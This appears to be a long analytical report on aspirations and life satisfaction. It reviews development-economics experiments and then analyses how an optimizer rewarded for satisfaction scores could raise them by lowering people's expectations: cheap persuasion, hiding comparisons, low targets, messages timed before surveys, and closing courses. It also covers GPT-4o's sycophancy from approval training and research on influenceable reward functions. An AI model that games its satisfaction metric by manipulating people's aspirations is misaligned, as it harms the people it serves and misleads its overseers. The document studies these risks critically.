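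Frustrated people may also turn to politics. Ray (2016) argues in *Aspirations and the Development Treadmill* that rising aspirations and fast economic growth can each inspire people in some circumstances and make them resentful in others. According to EDI's brief, great inequality may also lead to social conflict. Low aspirations have political effects too. The women Nussbaum described in Andhra Pradesh began to demand clean water only after they had met to discuss their circumstances. A government that kept aspirations low could leave the water dirty while its citizens remained satisfied and asked for little.

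### When a goal is too far away

In *Aspirations and Inequality* (2014, published in *Econometrica* in 2017), Garance Genicot and Ray model how aspirations affect saving and investment. Parents in the model divide what they have between their own consumption and their children's future, and they gain extra satisfaction if the child ends up above the level they aspire to. Genicot and Ray conclude that an aspiration moderately above a person's present position tends to encourage investment, while an even higher one may discourage it.

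A simplified example shows why. Suppose a family has 100 a month and must decide how much to save for its daughter's education. Saving *s* lowers the parents' satisfaction by *s*²/100 points, so each extra unit lowers it more than the one before. Each unit also adds 0.2 points, because any amount helps her. They gain another 5 points only if they save enough to reach the goal they have set for her.

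| Monthly saving the goal requires | Parents' points if they save 10 | Parents' points if they save enough for the goal | What they save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 30 | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| 40 | 1 | −3 | 10 |

Without a goal, the parents would save 10 a month. They save more as the goal rises, up to about 32 a month. If the goal requires more than that, the sacrifice is too great and they go back to saving 10. Genicot and Ray's own version is smoother, because the extra satisfaction grows as the child's wealth rises further above the aspiration, but the parents give up for the same reason.

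Suppose someone now persuades the parents to want less for their daughter. If their goal falls from 40 to 30, their satisfaction rises from 1 point to 2, and they save three times as much. If the goal falls from 30 to 10, their satisfaction rises to 6 points, but their daughter loses two-thirds of the savings. Satisfaction rises both times, so the parents' ratings could not show which change helped her.

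The model does not specify when an aspiration is too distant in practice. That depends on wages, schools, interest rates and how much hardship a family can bear. Researchers have mostly found out by changing people's aspirations and observing what happened afterward.

### Films in Ethiopia and big dreams in the Philippines

*The Future in Mind* (Bernard, Dercon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,152 households in 64 villages in Doba, a mountainous district in eastern Ethiopia where no surveyed household owned a television in 2010. The researchers invited the head and spouse of some randomly chosen households to watch four 15-minute documentaries about people from similar places who had worked their way out of poverty. One woman described starting a flour business by carrying heavy loads on her back. A man had planned and saved for three years to buy a water pump. A second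 group of households watched an Ethiopian comedy, and a third only answered the surveys. Nobody received money, and the documentaries probably gave viewers little new practical information.

Five years later, the researchers found 96% of the households again. The table compares those who had seen the documentaries with those who had seen nothing. Amounts are in dollars adjusted for purchasing power.

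| Five years after the screening | No film | Difference with documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| Daily work per adult | 326 minutes | +28 minutes |
| Spending on schooling | $19.17 | +$6.97 |
| Children aged 16–20 per household who had finished primary school | 0.07 | +0.09 |
| Months in the past year with too little food | 2.71 | −0.33 |
| Monthly food consumption per adult | $53.91 | No clear change |
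| Best possible life, ladder of 1–10 | 4.83 | +0.22 |
| Happiest possible life, ladder of 1–10 | 6.05 | No clear change |

Families who had seen the hour of documentaries spent 36% more on schooling and owned durable goods, such as phones and furniture, worth 29% more. Bernard and colleagues warn that the effect may be smaller elsewhere, because a screening was a memorable event in a place where most people watched television about once a year, if ever.

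These changes would barely have shown up in a satisfaction score. The ladder rating rose by less than a quarter of a step. People who had watched the comedy also gave slightly higher ratings, and the remaining difference of 0.12 between the two film groups could be due to chance. The adults were working longer and putting money into schooling and housing, while their food consumption stayed the same. The main beneficiaries may have been their children, who were not asked for a ladder rating.

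The documentaries raised aspirations. The researchers asked people what income and wealth they would like to achieve, and what education they would like for their eldest child. After five years, an index of the answers was 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations higher in the documentary group than in the other groups. For income, this was about a third of the original gap between the richest and poorest thirds of the villagers.

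The experiment is better evidence that the films changed behaviour than that they did so by raising aspirations. The rise in aspirations was smaller and less certain straight after the screening and six months later, yet by six months families had already nearly doubled their savings. Some people may have aspired to more because their investments had gone well. The films also strengthened viewers' belief that they controlled their own lives. Bernard and colleagues consider this a less likely explanation because that belief had returned to its earlier level after five years, while the investments continued. The belief could still have led families to start investing, since a family that has bought better tools can keep using them after its new confidence fades.

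Bernard and colleagues see no sign that the films led to frustration, because people worked more and their average ratings did not fall. Some families could still have been disappointed even though the average did not fall. Ethiopia's economy was also growing by almost 10% a year at the time, which probably made hard work more likely to be rewarded.

A trial in the Philippines had less favourable results. For *Aspirations and financial decisions* (2022), McKenzie, Mohpal and Yang worked with a lender in Sorsogon province whose clients were mostly women with very small businesses. They randomly assigned 190 borrowing groups to training in aspirations, training in financial skills, both or neither. The aspirations course had eight one-hour sessions in which loan officers asked clients to define their dreams and the steps towards them. According to one slide, people with small dreams see only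 barriers, while a big dream overcomes them.

About two years later, the researchers interviewed 2,464 clients. Those who had taken the aspirations course wanted to save 48% more for education than those who had not. Their total savings goals were 18% higher, but this difference could be due to chance. They had not actually saved more. On average, clients had saved about 5% of what they aimed for, and only ten people in the study had reached or passed their goals. The course also reduced clients' debt by 15% and investment in their businesses by 37%.

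McKenzie and colleagues suspect that clients set ambitious goals, failed to reach them, became frustrated and invested less. The timing fits this explanation, because borrowing fell only some time after the course. Clients' belief that their actions determined their financial success also weakened, although the course had tried to strengthen it.

This explanation has gaps, because nobody measured frustration and clients without any training had also reached only 5% of their goals. The course in financial skills also weakened clients' belief in personal control without raising their savings goals, so failed ambitions can't be the only cause. Perhaps clients had learnt how little room they had to save, since their households reported spending more each month than they earned.

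It is also unclear how much harm the course did. The lender charged interest equivalent to 48% a year, so a woman who borrowed less may have made a sensible decision. The total value of clients' businesses and household assets did not change. Still, the course was meant to help poor people save and invest. It raised their goals but did not increase their savings, and it reduced their investment.

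The two trials seem to fit Genicot and Ray's model, but they are hard to compare. The typical Ethiopian villager hoped for two to two and a half times his present income, which left him 58% short of his goal, while the average Filipino client was 95% short of hers. The first goal was a lifetime income and the second a savings target, and the trials also differed in the teaching and in the opportunities people had. The Ethiopians watched a man buy a pump of a kind they could imagine buying, while the Filipinos were told to dream bigger. The films may have worked better because they also showed the steps towards a goal, which Appadurai thought poor people lacked.

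McKenzie and colleagues also cite several surveys in which investment rose with aspirations up to a point and then fell. The surveys agree with the model but are weaker evidence than an experiment. For example, a family may invest little because it expects a drought, and its aspirations will then look too high for its circumstances.

### Lower plans and longer schooling in France

Towards the end of middle school, many low-achieving French pupils discover that selective high school programmes will not admit them. Some lose interest and later drop out. *Adjusting Your Dreams?* (Goux, Gurgand and Maurin, 2017) used a randomised trial to test whether principals could prevent this by holding a series of meetings to help such pupils choose plans better suited to their results.

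The meetings changed the plans of the least realistic pupils and reduced both grade repetition and dropout by 25% to 40%. For example, if 20 in every 100 pupils would have dropped out without the meetings, 5 to 8 of those 20 would have stayed.

These pupils resemble the parents in the savings example whose goal falls from 40 to 30. Aiming lower got them further, because their first plan would probably have ended in rejection and left them with no plan at all. Goux and colleagues note that economists usually explain dropping out as a choice pupils make when the rewards of staying seem too small to justify it. A pupil rejected by the programme he most wanted may see little reward in any other, even if a vocational course would suit him well.

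The result does not show that the pupils were content with less. A girl who still dreams of becoming an architect may apply for a technical drawing course because she has a better chance of getting in. She has lowered her plan but not her aspiration, as Ines the baker might. A lower dropout rate also does not show whether every pupil benefited. A boy whose marks were about to improve could have lost his chance of a selective programme because his principal judged him by last year's results.

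### Ambitious teenagers in Lima

Two decades after her household surveys, Graham studied aspirations in Peru again, with Julia Ruiz Pozuelo, in *Do high aspirations lead to better outcomes?* (Graham and Pozuelo, 2022). In 2017 they interviewed 400 people aged 18 and 19 in San Juan de Lurigancho, a large and relatively poor district of Lima. They asked directly what education and job the respondents wanted and whether they hoped to move away. This avoids the difficulty of separating aspirations from costs in answers to a question about minimum income. They interviewed 301 of the respondents again in early 2020.

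Few of these young people had lowered their hopes to fit their surroundings. Their parents were mostly builders, drivers, street vendors and domestic workers without a university education, yet 47% wanted a university degree and another 41% wanted a postgraduate one. Poverty made some difference, as 38% of those from poor households hoped for a postgraduate degree, compared with 56% of those from the best-off. Young people who had suffered more misfortunes, such as robbery or illness, aimed as high as the others. Almost all wanted to move, though half of them only wanted to move to another district in the same province.

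People whose educational aspirations were one standard deviation higher in 2017 were roughly 13 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) more likely to be enrolled full-time in 2020. They also spent more time on schoolwork, smoked less and had less unsafe sex. Aspirations to migrate had no clear relationship with enrolment, although people who hoped to move further away were more likely to take extra training such as language courses.

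Graham and Pozuelo then compared changes in each person's aspirations with changes in their behaviour, which removes the influence of anything fixed, such as the parents' education. The links with enrolment and schoolwork remained. Those with smoking and unsafe sex disappeared, so stable differences between people probably explain them. Graham and Pozuelo acknowledge that the remaining links don't prove cause and effect. For example, having to leave university because she can't pay may cause a student to stop hoping for a doctorate.

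The study also ended too early to show how many would be disappointed. Only four respondents had completed university by 2020, and the second interviews finished just before the pandemic reached Peru. Half of the respondents whom interviewers could not find again had moved away, some abroad, so the survey may have lost people who had achieved what they wanted.

A British study followed people for much longer. According to What Works Wellbeing's *All I have to do is dream*, teenagers born in 1958 who had higher aspirations tended to get more education and better jobs as adults. Those who did not get the kind of job they had hoped for had lower well-being. Someone who wanted to be a surgeon but became an engineer may therefore be less satisfied than if she had aimed lower, but still have a better job because of her higher ambition.

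### When wanting less costs something

Lowering an aspiration does the most harm when the person could have reached the original goal, or made a lot of progress towards it by trying. Poor parents in Doba who expected little for their children invested more in them after watching an hour of documentaries, and more of their older children finished primary school, so the parents' low expectations did not simply reflect the facts. If someone had instead persuaded them to be content with less schooling, the parents might have felt no loss, but their children would have lost out, perhaps without knowing what they had missed.

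Lowering an aspiration helps most when the original goal is out of reach and an easier one is still worthwhile. The French pupils gained because a less selective programme kept them in education. The Filipino clients might have benefited more from a savings goal they could reach in a few months than from a dream that nearly all of them failed to reach, but the trial did not test smaller goals.

How easily a person can change course later also matters. A shopkeeper who sets a modest savings target this year can raise it next year, but a girl who leaves school at 14 because she has stopped hoping for anything more will find it much harder to return at 24, especially if she has children by then. In Lima, respondents who had already married or had a child had lower educational aspirations. Mistakenly lowering aspirations is therefore more dangerous for a child than for most adults, even if it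 raises their satisfaction ratings by the same amount.

Many obstacles are also easier to remove than they seem to the person facing them. By 2020, half of the young people in Lima were no longer in full-time education, and those who had left mostly blamed a lack of money. Advice to aim lower might have spared some of them disappointment, but a scholarship would have let them continue. Recommending a lower goal may be the kindest choice for an adviser who can offer only advice, but it is harder to justify for a government that could pay the fees.

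## When a system rewarded for satisfaction gains by lowering expectations

A government that could pay a student's fees may find it cheaper to persuade her to want less. Suppose it leaves the choice to an optimizer, a system that picks whichever actions most raise a measured score. The result then depends on what each option costs and how much it raises the score, so the system could lower her expectations even if nobody wishes her harm.

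### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a system allocates a small district's budget, and its only target is the district's average life satisfaction. The district has 10,000 households, each with an income of 100 a month, and the system has 1.2 million to spend this year. It can spend the whole budget on grants of 10 a month to every household, or it can pay for messages that lower what people regard as enough.

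The satisfaction equation gives the value of each option. With the same invented weights as before, 1 for income and 0.6 for aspirations, a 10% rise in income adds 0.095 points to a household's satisfaction. Lowering its aspiration by the same proportion, say from 110 to 100, adds 0.057 points, or 0.6 times as much. The messages are therefore the better buy if they cost less than 0.6 times as much as the grant. For any weights, the optimizer picks the messages if

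*cost of lowering aspirations / cost of raising income < γ / β*

where both costs are for the same proportional change.

Once people get used to the grant and their aspirations have also risen by 10%, the grant is worth only 0.038 points, because the higher aspirations have cancelled 60% of the original gain. The limit becomes *γ* / (*β − γ*), or 1.5, so the messages can cost up to 1.5 times as much as the grant and still raise the score by more.

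| What the 1.2 million buys | Gain at first | Gain later, if lowered aspirations stay low | Gain later, if half the fall is undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grant of 10% | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Messages at 600,000 for each 10% step | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.057 |
| Messages at 900,000 for each 10% step | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.038 |

Estimates from real surveys put the limit both above and below these figures. With Stutzer's Swiss weights, lowering aspirations is at first the better option if it costs less than 0.88 times as much as raising income. After aspirations have risen as far as his results suggest, the limit is about 1.8. Knight and Gunatilaka's weights from rural China give much lower limits, 0.35 at first and 0.44 later. All four numbers assume that the income people called sufficient or necessary measures their aspirations, not their living costs.

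The comparison also depends on the household's income. Raising income by 10% costs 5 a month for a household on 50 and 50 a month for a household on 500, while sending a message costs about the same for either. If lowering aspirations by 10% costs 4 a month per household, the ratio of that cost to the cost of raising income is 0.8 for the poor household and 0.08 for the rich one. An optimizer that counted only first effects would therefore give money to the poor household and send messages to the rich one. But after aspirations catch up with income, messages are the less expensive way to raise satisfaction whenever the ratio is below 1.5, so the poor household gets messages too.

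Most of the cost of a message is in preparing it, so the cost per person falls as the audience grows. Grants don't get cheaper this way, since the ten-thousandth costs as much as the first. A system responsible for a whole country would therefore have a stronger incentive to use messages than one responsible for a single village.

Taken literally, the equation also sets no lower limit on aspirations, so each halving adds another 0.42 points, however little people already want. In reality, the answer scale ends at 10, and nobody can persuade a hungry family for long that half its food is enough.

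### When lowered aspirations drift back

Messages that change neither people's own incomes nor their reference group's will probably lose their effect over time. If only half of the fall in aspirations remains when the interviewers call, both limits halve, from 0.6 to 0.3 and from 1.5 to 0.75. The messages in the table that cost 900,000 per step then match the grant, because they cost exactly 0.75 times as much.

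The drift of aspirations back up offers limited protection, because the system can repeat the messages. Suppose half the fall is reversed each year. Using messages to keep aspirations one step lower then costs 600,000 in the first year and 300,000 in each later year, still far less than the grant, which costs 1.2 million every year.

The result changes if the district can spend the money on something that lasts. Suppose an irrigation channel costs 1.2 million once and raises incomes by 10% for twenty years. Holding aspirations one step lower for the same twenty years would cost 6.3 million. An optimizer with a long horizon would build the channel, but one targeting this year's score would still choose the messages, which gain 0.114 points in the first year compared with 0.095 for the channel. It would gain most by sending them in the weeks before the survey.

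Some effects of lowering people's aspirations last after the aspirations recover. A girl who leaves school at 14 because a campaign persuaded her that schooling was pointless may want an education again at 20. By then her income is lower than it would have been, so she is less satisfied than if nobody had interfered. A system that ran for only two years would have counted her case as a success because it would have ended before her aspirations recovered.

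Hiding the reference group could keep expectations low for longer than persuasion would. If people don't know what others earn, or how long patients wait in the next town, their aspirations stay low until they find out. The system then has a continuing incentive to keep that information from them.

### When opportunity lowers the score

Even an optimizer that could not lower aspirations could do harm by avoiding whatever raises them. Suppose a training course raises a young woman's income from 100 to 150 and introduces her to places where 250 is a normal wage. If her aspiration rises from 100 to 250, her higher income adds 0.41 points to her satisfaction and her higher aspiration subtracts 0.55. She becomes a frustrated achiever, and the system is penalized for the net loss of 0.14 points even though it raised her income.

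The score can also fall when every trainee is more satisfied. Suppose the district has a hundred school-leavers and ten places on the course. The ten trainees double their incomes and raise their aspirations by half, so each gains 0.45 points. The other ninety see what has become possible, and their aspirations rise by 10% while their incomes stay the same, so each loses 0.057 points. In total, the trainees gain 4.5 points and the others lose 5.1. Because the course lowers the district's average, a system rewarded for raising that average would close it.

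This result depends on how much the others' aspirations rise. The course lowers the average at the 10% assumed here, but would raise it if the figure were below about 9%. Hope might also raise the score when the district announces the course, as in Hirschman's tunnel, before it falls when most applicants learn that they have no place. A system with a short horizon would then gain from announcing courses, even though running them would lower its score.

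The surveys in Peru and Russia provide weaker evidence that earning more lowers satisfaction than the phrase "frustrated achiever" suggests, and the Ethiopian documentaries raised aspirations without lowering average satisfaction ratings. On this evidence, a system rewarded for satisfaction would usually gain by helping people earn more.

The Tongan visa lottery is the clearest exception, because the winners reported being less happy despite earning far more. A system that set New Zealand's immigration policy to maximize the migrants' reported happiness would have ended the lottery.

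### Ways to lower expectations without changing conditions

An optimizer could lower expectations in several ways, most of them familiar from ordinary administration. Each also has an honest use, so it is hard to write a rule against any of them.

| Method | Invented example | When the same step is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding comparisons | A housing office stops publishing waiting times for each town | The towns differ so much that the ranking misleads people |
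| Setting low targets | A clinic that usually sees patients within nine weeks promises twelve | Twelve weeks is its honest estimate |
| Framing outcomes | A jobs service compares this year's wages with those in the worst year of a recession | People have asked how far the recovery has gone |
| Discouraging ambitious plans | A careers chatbot steers a student with good marks towards the nearest course | Her first choice would almost certainly reject her and leave her with no place |

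Experiments in local government provide good evidence that comparisons affect satisfaction. *Performance Measures and Democracy* reports field and laboratory experiments that gave randomly chosen citizens a cue about their council's relative performance. Their satisfaction rose when the cue was good and fell when it was bad. In field experiments on household recycling, James and Moseley found that citizens thought less of a service after learning that it performed poorly, both in absolute terms and compared with others, and more of it after learning that it performed well.

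The recycling service was the same whichever leaflet people had read. A council could therefore raise its satisfaction score by publicising a good ranking or withholding a poor one, and an optimizer running both kinds of council would learn to publish only the good rankings. The cues in the leaflets had no evident direct effect on whether people intended to vote for their local incumbents, so a higher satisfaction score does not necessarily benefit a government politically.

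### Public services that exceed low expectations

Setting low targets could raise satisfaction according to expectancy disconfirmation, a theory used in research on consumers and public services. It holds that people are satisfied when a service turns out better than they expected and dissatisfied when it turns out worse. James (2011), in *Managing Citizens' Expectations of Public Service Performance*, adds that expectations also influence which services citizens choose and whether they speak up about them. Lower expectations might thus both raise the score and reduce complaints, and the government would lose one of its ways of finding out what was wrong.

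British austerity looks like a national example of gains from lowered expectations. *Great expectations* (Shipton, Skinner and colleagues, 2017), a report for the research company Ipsos, compares polls from 1998 and 2016. The share of respondents who said public services exceeded their expectations rose from 5% to 18%, yet the share who thought services had got worse over the previous five years also rose, from 33% to 40%. The report concludes that expectations had probably fallen after years of messages about the lack of money, and calls the period a "live experiment" in expectations management that seems to have worked.

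The first poll took place twelve years before the cuts began, and much besides the messages changed between the two polls, so this was not a scientific experiment. The two findings can also both be true without any change in expectations, since someone who found a hospital surprisingly good on one visit may still believe from the news that hospitals are getting worse. The comparison also doesn't show what the government intended when it talked about austerity.

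The report distinguishes predictive expectations, which are what a customer thinks will happen, from normative expectations, which are what she thinks ought to happen. Someone who expects to wait a year for an operation may be pleased to wait ten months and still think that two months would be right. In that case, the messages have lowered her prediction but not her aspiration. She would say that the service had exceeded her expectations, but she might rate her life, or her government, no higher than before.

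Experiments give mixed support to the idea that officials can manage satisfaction this way. In one, researchers gave people statements that raised or lowered their expectations of street cleaning, then showed them photographs of cleaner or dirtier streets. The photographs changed how satisfied people were, but the statements made no significant difference. People's own expectations were related to their satisfaction, perhaps because both reflected their general attitude to government. Someone who trusts the council, for example, would expect clean streets and also see them as clean.

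The political scientist Gregg Van Ryzin published an experimental test of the theory in 2013. FORRT's *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy-Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication and one with mixed results. The mixed one included three experiments, two of which matched the original. The third suggested that a cue about what to expect changes how people interpret service they have already had. If so, an official could improve people's ratings of last year's rubbish collection by lowering their expectations of the service this year.

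*A dynamic study of citizen satisfaction* interviewed 654 people in Hong Kong four times. Expectations drove satisfaction, but satisfaction was also relatively stable over time. An optimizer would therefore not move the score very far with either better streets or cleverer messages.

None of this research is about aspirations for a whole life. Few people have strong feelings about how clean a street should be, and most could change their minds without giving anything up. Persuading a mother that her son doesn't need to finish school should be harder and would do far more damage.

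### Advertising, status and gloomy posts

The economist Richard Layard proposed reducing wants openly, through laws. In *Happiness* (2005), he compared the race for status to pollution, because one person's rise in rank makes others feel worse off. He argued that income taxes could discourage this race, and he also supported limits on advertising to children.

Such measures could count as expectation management, since they are meant to make people more content with what they have. Unlike the district's messages, they are visible to voters, who can repeal them, and a government can spend the tax on clinics. It also matters which wants disappear. Rosa loses much more by never hearing that a clinic could treat her anaemia than a child loses by never seeing an advertisement for a toy, although the satisfaction score rises in both cases.

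In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a two-month campaign against the "malicious incitement" of negative emotions online. According to Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments*, the stated aim was a more civil and rational online environment. The targets included violent images, false rumours about disasters, and hostility between groups. They also included claims such as "hard work is useless" and "education is useless", the use of isolated bad cases to spread a bleak outlook, and excessively self-deprecating memes.

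Journalists disagree more about how to interpret the campaign than about its facts. According to a SpaceDaily report, the notice could refer to "lying flat", young Chinese people's term for rejecting a gruelling working life. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) lists criticism of "unambitious young people" and mockery of "bizarre bosses" among the topics that a widely shared online text treated as negative. Index on Censorship reports that the campaign targeted three well-known influencers. China Media Project, whose director opposes such campaigns, argues that the rules are so vague that platforms will delete more than they need to.

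Newsgd's summary of the regulator's statement doesn't mention a satisfaction score or suggest that officials wanted people to settle for less. Read literally, the statement would have the opposite effect, because people who believe that hard work and education are useless already have low aspirations. The campaign is a precedent only for a government changing which moods people encounter online and which they feel safe expressing.

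Seeing less complaint could affect people's survey answers in two ways. They may compare their lives with a more cheerful picture, which could make them more hopeful or more dissatisfied. Or they may learn that gloom is unwelcome and give the interviewer a higher number without feeling any better, which would resemble Leila's case. A system optimizing for that number would receive the same reward whether people gave it out of fear or contentment.

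### How far AI can move people

All these methods depend on changing people's minds, which until recently took a lot of human labour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI systems do it. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the subjects, were paid to prepare and could earn bonuses.

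Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. Unless someone checked, a system rewarded for satisfaction would therefore gain little from telling people the truth about what they can hope for.

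The effect extended to donations. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers went back to 2,782 participants five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If aspirations recovered at the same rate, only about a seventh of the reduction would remain at the next yearly survey. The messages in the district would then have to cost less than about 0.09 times as much as the grant, or 0.2 times once aspirations had caught up with income. Automated conversations might still be cheap enough, and the system could hold another one just before the survey.

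This calculation takes a rate of decay measured in discussions of British policies, where most participants had little at stake, and applies it to aspirations. Someone who aspires to own a house has spent years planning for it and has relatives who keep asking about it, so the aspiration may be harder to shift and quicker to return. But it may be easier to shift in someone who already doubts that she will succeed. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test either case.

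People seem willing to act on what an AI system tells them about their own lives. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 British adults talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the advice. Among those who had discussed careers, the figure was 65%. High-stakes advice was about as likely to change what people did as low-stakes advice.

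For comparison, 60% of the control group said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions about their hobbies. All the answers were self-reports, and some participants may have wanted to seem cooperative. The researchers filtered out harmful advice, so the trial can't show whether people would have followed bad suggestions. *Tailored to you* (2026) mentions a later experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when an AI system justified it badly.

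In the trial, following personal advice brought no detectable lasting benefit. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed their problems felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. A careers chatbot might change which jobs thousands of people apply for while their well-being scores stayed level for weeks, so the scores would contain almost no information about whether the advice was good. If discouraging ambitious plans then spared people some disappointment before the next survey, even a small rise in the scores would lead an optimizer to favour that advice.

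Repeated use over months may have effects that a single conversation does not. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed American users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and 439 of them completed a second survey. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted lower well-being, partly through less time with other people. But lonely or unhappy people may turn to such chatbots more, and this kind of survey cannot rule that out.

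### What systems learn from approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

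Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company went ahead because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so the only warning came from the expert testers, whose impressions were hard to quantify.

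This is evidence that training on approval can produce behaviour that raises the rating without helping the person who gives it. It is not evidence that such training lowers aspirations; if anything, the flattery raised them. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* in which chatbots tended to side with people who asked for personal advice, even those who described harmful or illegal behaviour. For example, a user who says she is leaving her job to open a restaurant is more likely to hear that she is brave than that most restaurants fail.

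The difference probably comes from when the rating arrives. A thumbs up comes within seconds, when encouragement is pleasant and has had no bad consequences yet. A life satisfaction survey comes months later, when the restaurant may have closed. A system trained on the thumbs up would encourage the plan, while one trained on the survey might learn that people who never tried were more content, but neither would learn whether she could cook.

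The trials of persuasion and advice and OpenAI's account separately show that AI systems can change opinions, that people report acting on their advice, and that training on approval can reward the wrong behaviour. None of them describes a system lowering a population's aspirations to raise a satisfaction score. Such a system would have to combine all three effects, over a longer period and on a matter people care about more.

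One obvious response is to reward effects that appear later. OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, also criticises training on approval at the end of each reply. It calls on AI companies to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term results, such as less regret and steady progress towards users' goals.

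Rewarding satisfaction over a longer period should reduce flattery, because people have time to find out that the praise was empty. It is less effective against lasting drops in aspiration. A student who gives up a degree for a short certificate may make steady progress towards her new goal, regret nothing and remain satisfied for years.

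## Safeguards against raising the score through expectations

Such a student's satisfaction is a poor test of the advice she received, because the advice also changed the standard by which she judges her life. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the general problem of what an AI system should aim for when its actions can change the preferences that determine its reward. Their evidence is mathematics and small invented examples, which are enough to explain why the obvious remedies can fail.

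### A model of changeable preferences

Researchers often describe a system that makes decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step the system acts, the state of the world changes, and a fixed rule determines the system's reward based on what happened. The system tries to collect as much reward as possible over a number of steps, called its horizon.

Carroll and colleagues let the rule change. They add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. An action can now change θ as well as the world:

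*total reward = R(events at step 1; θ) + R(events at step 2; θ) + …*

The designer has to decide whether each term uses the person's initial θ, their θ at that step, or some other θ.

In one of the paper's examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and a system can show him some. The system loses 100 points for the first one, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one after that. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur breaks even after the second and comes out ahead from the third, though the original Bob would have wanted it never to start. Carroll and colleagues call this case "normatively ambiguous", because no course of action is best under all the preferences Bob could come to have.

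A longer horizon can make this worse. Carroll and colleagues prove that when influence changes a person permanently, and the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will choose the influence, however much reward it loses at first. Suppose a campaign lowers satisfaction by a point in its first year but leaves people 0.1 points more satisfied in every later year. After ten of those later years, the gains have made up for the loss. Short horizons have a different problem, because they favor influence such as misleading headlines, which earn clicks today but lose readers' trust later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

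### Eight choices of whose preferences count

The paper compares eight objectives, which Joseph's case can illustrate. He felt better once he gave up the idea of owning a house. Suppose a system could either help him save for a house or persuade him to stop wanting one.

| Objective | Preferences that determine the reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those Joseph has at each moment | Persuasion pays, because his later contentment outweighs his early annoyance |
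| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Persuasion pays even more, because his early objections don't count |
| Initial reward | Those he had at the start | If he decides for himself that he would rather travel, the system still pushes him to save |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | The system has no reason to help him think better about what he wants |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Even showing him house prices might change what he wants, so the system can do very little |
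| Myopic reward | Those he has now, ignoring all later steps | Soothing remarks pay if they please him today |
| Privileged reward | Those the designers consider correct | The designers have to know what Joseph ought to want |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | The system may act only if no possible Joseph would have preferred it to do nothing |

Initial reward has two further faults, although it seems like the natural answer to expectation management. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one. A person's first wish may also be a mistake. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. A system that optimizes for that ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet and hates it, yet it has succeeded by his original standard.

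ParetoUD (the "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability), proposed by Carroll and colleagues, is the most cautious. It would allow getting Joseph's landlord to mend the roof, since Joseph benefits whether or not he still wants a house. It would rule out persuading him to stop wanting one. It might also rule out helping him save, because if he lost interest in houses he would rather spend the money. In several of the paper's examples, the only policy it permits is to do nothing.

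The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. They assume that the system knows what people want and how their wants will change, which no real system does. Carroll and colleagues reply that the difficulty would remain even with perfect knowledge. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. For example, if Bob hated his first piano lesson and loved all the later ones, few people would blame his teacher. People therefore can't decide which influence is acceptable from the numbers alone.

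### Later work on limits and updating

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that when the moral judgements of people giving feedback vary over time, whether a system should follow a changed preference depends on why it changed. One relevant factor is whether the person had considered all the information in front of them.

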